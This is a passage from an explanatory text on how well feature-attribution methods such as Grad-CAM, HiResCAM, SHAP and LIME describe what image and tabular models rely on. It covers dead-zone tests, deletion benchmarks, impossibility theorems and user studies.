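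The remaining cells have wide receptive fields, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network correctly classified 66.5% of validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the block.

The test images showed two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one in the dead zone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 of them by joining parts of two photographs and another 100 with an image generator. To measure each map's activity in the dead zone, they calculated the square root of the sum of squared values there as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map.

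| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The correct score is zero, and a map with the same brightness everywhere would score 49. A score of 22.7 means about 5% of the map's total squared brightness lies in the dead zone. Grad-CAM placed most of its highlights in the part of the image the network could use, but the map could still mislead a user about the second animal.

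Grad-CAM can highlight regions the model does not use because it gives each feature map a single weight. A feature map that raises the class score through its upper cells gets a positive weight, and the same weight applies to its lower cells, so Grad-CAM highlights those too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's average value in the unused region is above zero wherever the image contains something. This happens because values there are equally likely to be positive or negative before ReLU, which removes only the negative ones.

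HiResCAM makes a different error, which its perfect score does not reflect. It gives zero to every cell with blocked weights, and its enlarged map is blank over 61% of the photograph, even though the network can use more than half of that blank area through the receptive fields of the upper cells.

The same network would be an easy test for methods that hide pixels. Covering a patch that lies entirely inside the dead zone can't change the output, so the patch's exact marginal SHAP score is zero. LIME could give the patch a small score because of sampling noise or the kernel. Either method could give a high score to a superpixel that crosses the boundary, and the heat map would then highlight part of the dead zone.

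This failure depends on the network's design, because averaging the gradients loses no information in a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues hope to extend their theory to ResNet-like networks.

### Deleting and restoring units

In a deletion test, an explanation scores well if the model's output falls quickly as the explanation's top-ranked units are removed. In an insertion test, it scores well if the output rises quickly as those units are added back. Researchers can run both tests on any model without knowing how it works, but they have to choose what replaces a removed unit, and that choice can change which method scores best.

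Suppose a model's output is the brightness of patch 1 plus three times the brightness of patch 2. The patches have brightness 0.8 and 0.3, so the output is 1.7. Against a black reference, SHAP and LIME give the patches scores of 0.8 and 0.9, so patch 2 ranks first. Against a white reference, the scores are −0.2 and −2.1, so patch 1 ranks first. The table shows the output before deletion, after one step and after two.

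| Replacement in the test | Patch 1 removed first | Patch 2 removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.7, 0.9, 0 | 1.7, 0.8, 0 |
| White | 1.7, 1.9, 4.0 | 1.7, 3.8, 4.0 |

Lower outputs are better in this test, so the explanation whose reference color matches the one used in the test, black or white, scores better. Both explanations describe the model correctly. Han and colleagues' life-expectancy experiment showed the same effect on real data.

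Grad-CAM doesn't remove any part of the image, so the method doesn't determine which values should replace removed pixels in a test. Its weak rank correlation with occlusion maps, which measure the effect of covering parts of the image, may be due to this difference as well as to errors in the maps.

Deletion scores also depend on the network. In the all-three network, the best possible order gives outputs of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.2. In the any-one network, it gives 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.6. A perfect explanation of the any-one network could therefore have a worse deletion score than an explanation of the all-three network. Only the order of the attributions matters, so doubling them all or adding 10 to each would not change the deletion score.

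Lundberg and Lee used a form of deletion to compare SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT on a network that reads handwritten digits. For each image of an 8, they used each method's scores to choose 20% of the pixels to mask so that the prediction would turn into a 3, then measured how far the odds shifted. Methods whose scores were closer to Shapley values did better. LIME and SHAP both used 50,000 samples, and LIME scored single pixels instead of superpixels, which made the comparison fairer than most. But the test covered only 20 images and one pair of digits, so it is weak evidence of how the methods compare on photographs.

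### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that SHAP scores can be no better than guessing for questions such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the references. It is linear if its explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model.

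A model with one feature shows why this happens. Suppose an applicant earns $50,000 and gets an output of 0.6. The reference applicants earn $20,000 or $80,000, with equal probability, and three different models all return 0.3 for both:

- In model A, the output is still rising at $50,000. It peaks at $55,000 and then falls.
- In model B, the output peaks at $45,000 and is already falling at $50,000.
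- In model C, the output is flat between $45,000 and $55,000.

With only one feature, completeness means its score must be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in all three models. But a small raise would help the applicant in model A, hurt them in B and make no difference in C.

Now suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the score whether a raise would help. A and B have identical scores, so the rule gives "yes" with the same probability, q, for both. It is right about A with probability q and right about B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score and tossed a weighted coin. The theorem shows that, in general, the worst-case chance of correctly detecting a behaviour plus the worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out cannot exceed 1.

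Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse (finding changes that would improve an outcome) and to identifying spurious features (those the model should not rely on). In the example, a user who wants to know whether income matters at all near $50,000 can't tell A from C.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input barely restricts its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the average, so a user who knows the distance can recover the weight. Second, at least some of the references must not be very close to the input. If the bank compared the applicant only with people earning $49,900, a user could work out the local slope from the score.

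The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often SHAP misleads people in practice. Real networks may rarely behave like A and B while also having equal averages. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets. LIME sometimes did better than SHAP on tabular data, but all the methods were close to chance on images. The theorem doesn't cover LIME and Grad-CAM because they are not complete, but that alone is no reason to expect better results from them.

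SHAP can still divide the difference between an output and the average output among the features. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly to answer a question about nearby inputs. The applicant's adviser could enter $52,000 and see whether the output rises. This answers the question for that one change, but covering many features or combinations of them takes more queries.

Recourse can also conflict with stability. Suppose a model accepts values below 40 or above 60 and rejects those in between. The shorter route to acceptance is down for someone at 48 and up for someone at 52. A score whose sign gives the direction must either jump somewhere between 48 and 52 or pass through zero, where it indicates neither direction even though both lead to acceptance.

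In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. If two columns are identical, one training run may produce a model that uses the first and the next run a model that uses the second. A faithful ranking would then have to switch the two columns between runs, which would make it unstable.

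Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. If two columns are identical and the training runs use them equally often, their average scores would tie. That result is stable, but it no longer shows which column a particular model uses. They checked their proofs by computer, which guards against errors in logic but doesn't settle whether an analyst needs all three properties.

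### What people could do with the explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The researchers trained both on the same collection of newsgroup posts, but removed many misleading words from the second classifier's training data. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%), but the second was more accurate on a new collection of web pages (69.0% against 57.3%), so the second was the better choice for real use.

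Each worker saw six posts, each with six words highlighted as the explanation. Each combination of explanation method and way of choosing posts was tested with 100 workers. Most workers picked the better classifier with every combination, and more did so with LIME than with the greedy method. Choosing posts that covered a wide range of important words also helped. The experiment had no group that saw the posts without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations themselves contributed.

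Other workers used LIME to improve the worse classifier. Ten people marked words that it should ignore, and the researchers retrained it separately for each person. In each of two more rounds, five new people worked on each classifier, resulting in 250 classifiers by the end. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the workers were machine-learning experts and they spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each round. This is stronger evidence than a rating because the explanations led to changes in the classifier, and the researchers could measure their effect.

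In their best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them.

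| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

LIME helped most of the students find the flaw, but the students answered the same questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look without LIME. Snow is also easy to recognize as the cause once an explanation highlights the background.

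Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 online workers which of two objects a visualization showed. The test used 90 image-class pairs, each visualized in four styles, with nine answers for each image. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation.

The 61.23% result is for Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the weight-scrambling test, not for the plain Grad-CAM map, which passed it. Guided Grad-CAM could achieve this result and still fail the test because people can use the coarse map to find the right animal even if they are wrong about which details the network used.

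In a second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and AlexNet when both networks had made the same correct prediction. VGG-16 was more accurate, with an average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16, the average score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. The workers thus showed most of their preference for VGG-16 even with guided backpropagation, which barely responds to what a network has learned. They may have been judging how clear the pictures looked.

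Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP matches the way people divide credit. They gave 30 people the fever-and-cough problem and 52 people a story about three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and won a joint prize of $5, set by the best score. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men split the first $4 equally and the first man alone earns the last dollar. The most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

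This result supports SHAP as an intuitive rule for sharing credit. It does not test faithfulness, because the participants knew exactly how each outcome came about, unlike people who use SHAP on a neural network. Readers also can't tell from the most common answer how many participants gave a different one.

An attribution method can be right about the model and still agree poorly with people. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with records of where people looked to answer 1,374 questions about pictures, and found a rank correlation of only 0.136. The network may have relied on different regions than people did, in which case a faithful map should differ from the human records.

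### Persuading people and helping them predict

An explanation can make someone trust a model without helping them anticipate what it will do. Many user studies measure trust or preference but not whether people can anticipate the model. Cian and colleagues measured trust in their LEGO study, and Rashid and colleagues measured preferences between heat maps. In Draelos and Carin's comparison, workers often preferred Grad-CAM's smoother maps even though HiResCAM described those networks exactly. A designer who followed such preferences could make explanations less faithful to the model.

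To measure understanding, researchers can show one group explanations and another group only the inputs and outputs. Both groups then predict the model's output for new inputs or for altered versions of inputs they have seen. If the first group does no better, the explanations haven't helped with that task, however convincing people found them.

Ribeiro and colleagues simulated this test. They marked a random 25% of the words in their product reviews as untrustworthy and checked whether removing those words changed each prediction. A simulated user had to judge from the explanation alone whether the prediction would change. The table shows the range of F1 scores across four types of classifier and two sets of reviews. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, given here out of 100.

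| Explanation | F1 score |
|---|---|
| LIME | 91.8–96.7 |
| Parzen (gradient of a global surrogate) | 81.7–94.3 |
| Greedy removal | 45.0–58.1 |
| Random words | 14.2–14.8 |

The two weakest methods were at a disadvantage because they gave no effect sizes, so the simulated user distrusted a prediction if its explanation contained even one untrustworthy word. Ten randomly chosen words would all be trustworthy only about 6% of the time. The comparison between LIME and Parzen is fairer because the user could subtract the effects of untrustworthy words for both.

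LIME's coefficients therefore contained enough information to predict how these text classifiers would respond when words were removed, which is close to how LIME itself perturbs text. The simulated user also did the subtraction without mistakes, which would be much harder for a person looking at a bar chart or at five highlighted superpixels with no numbers.
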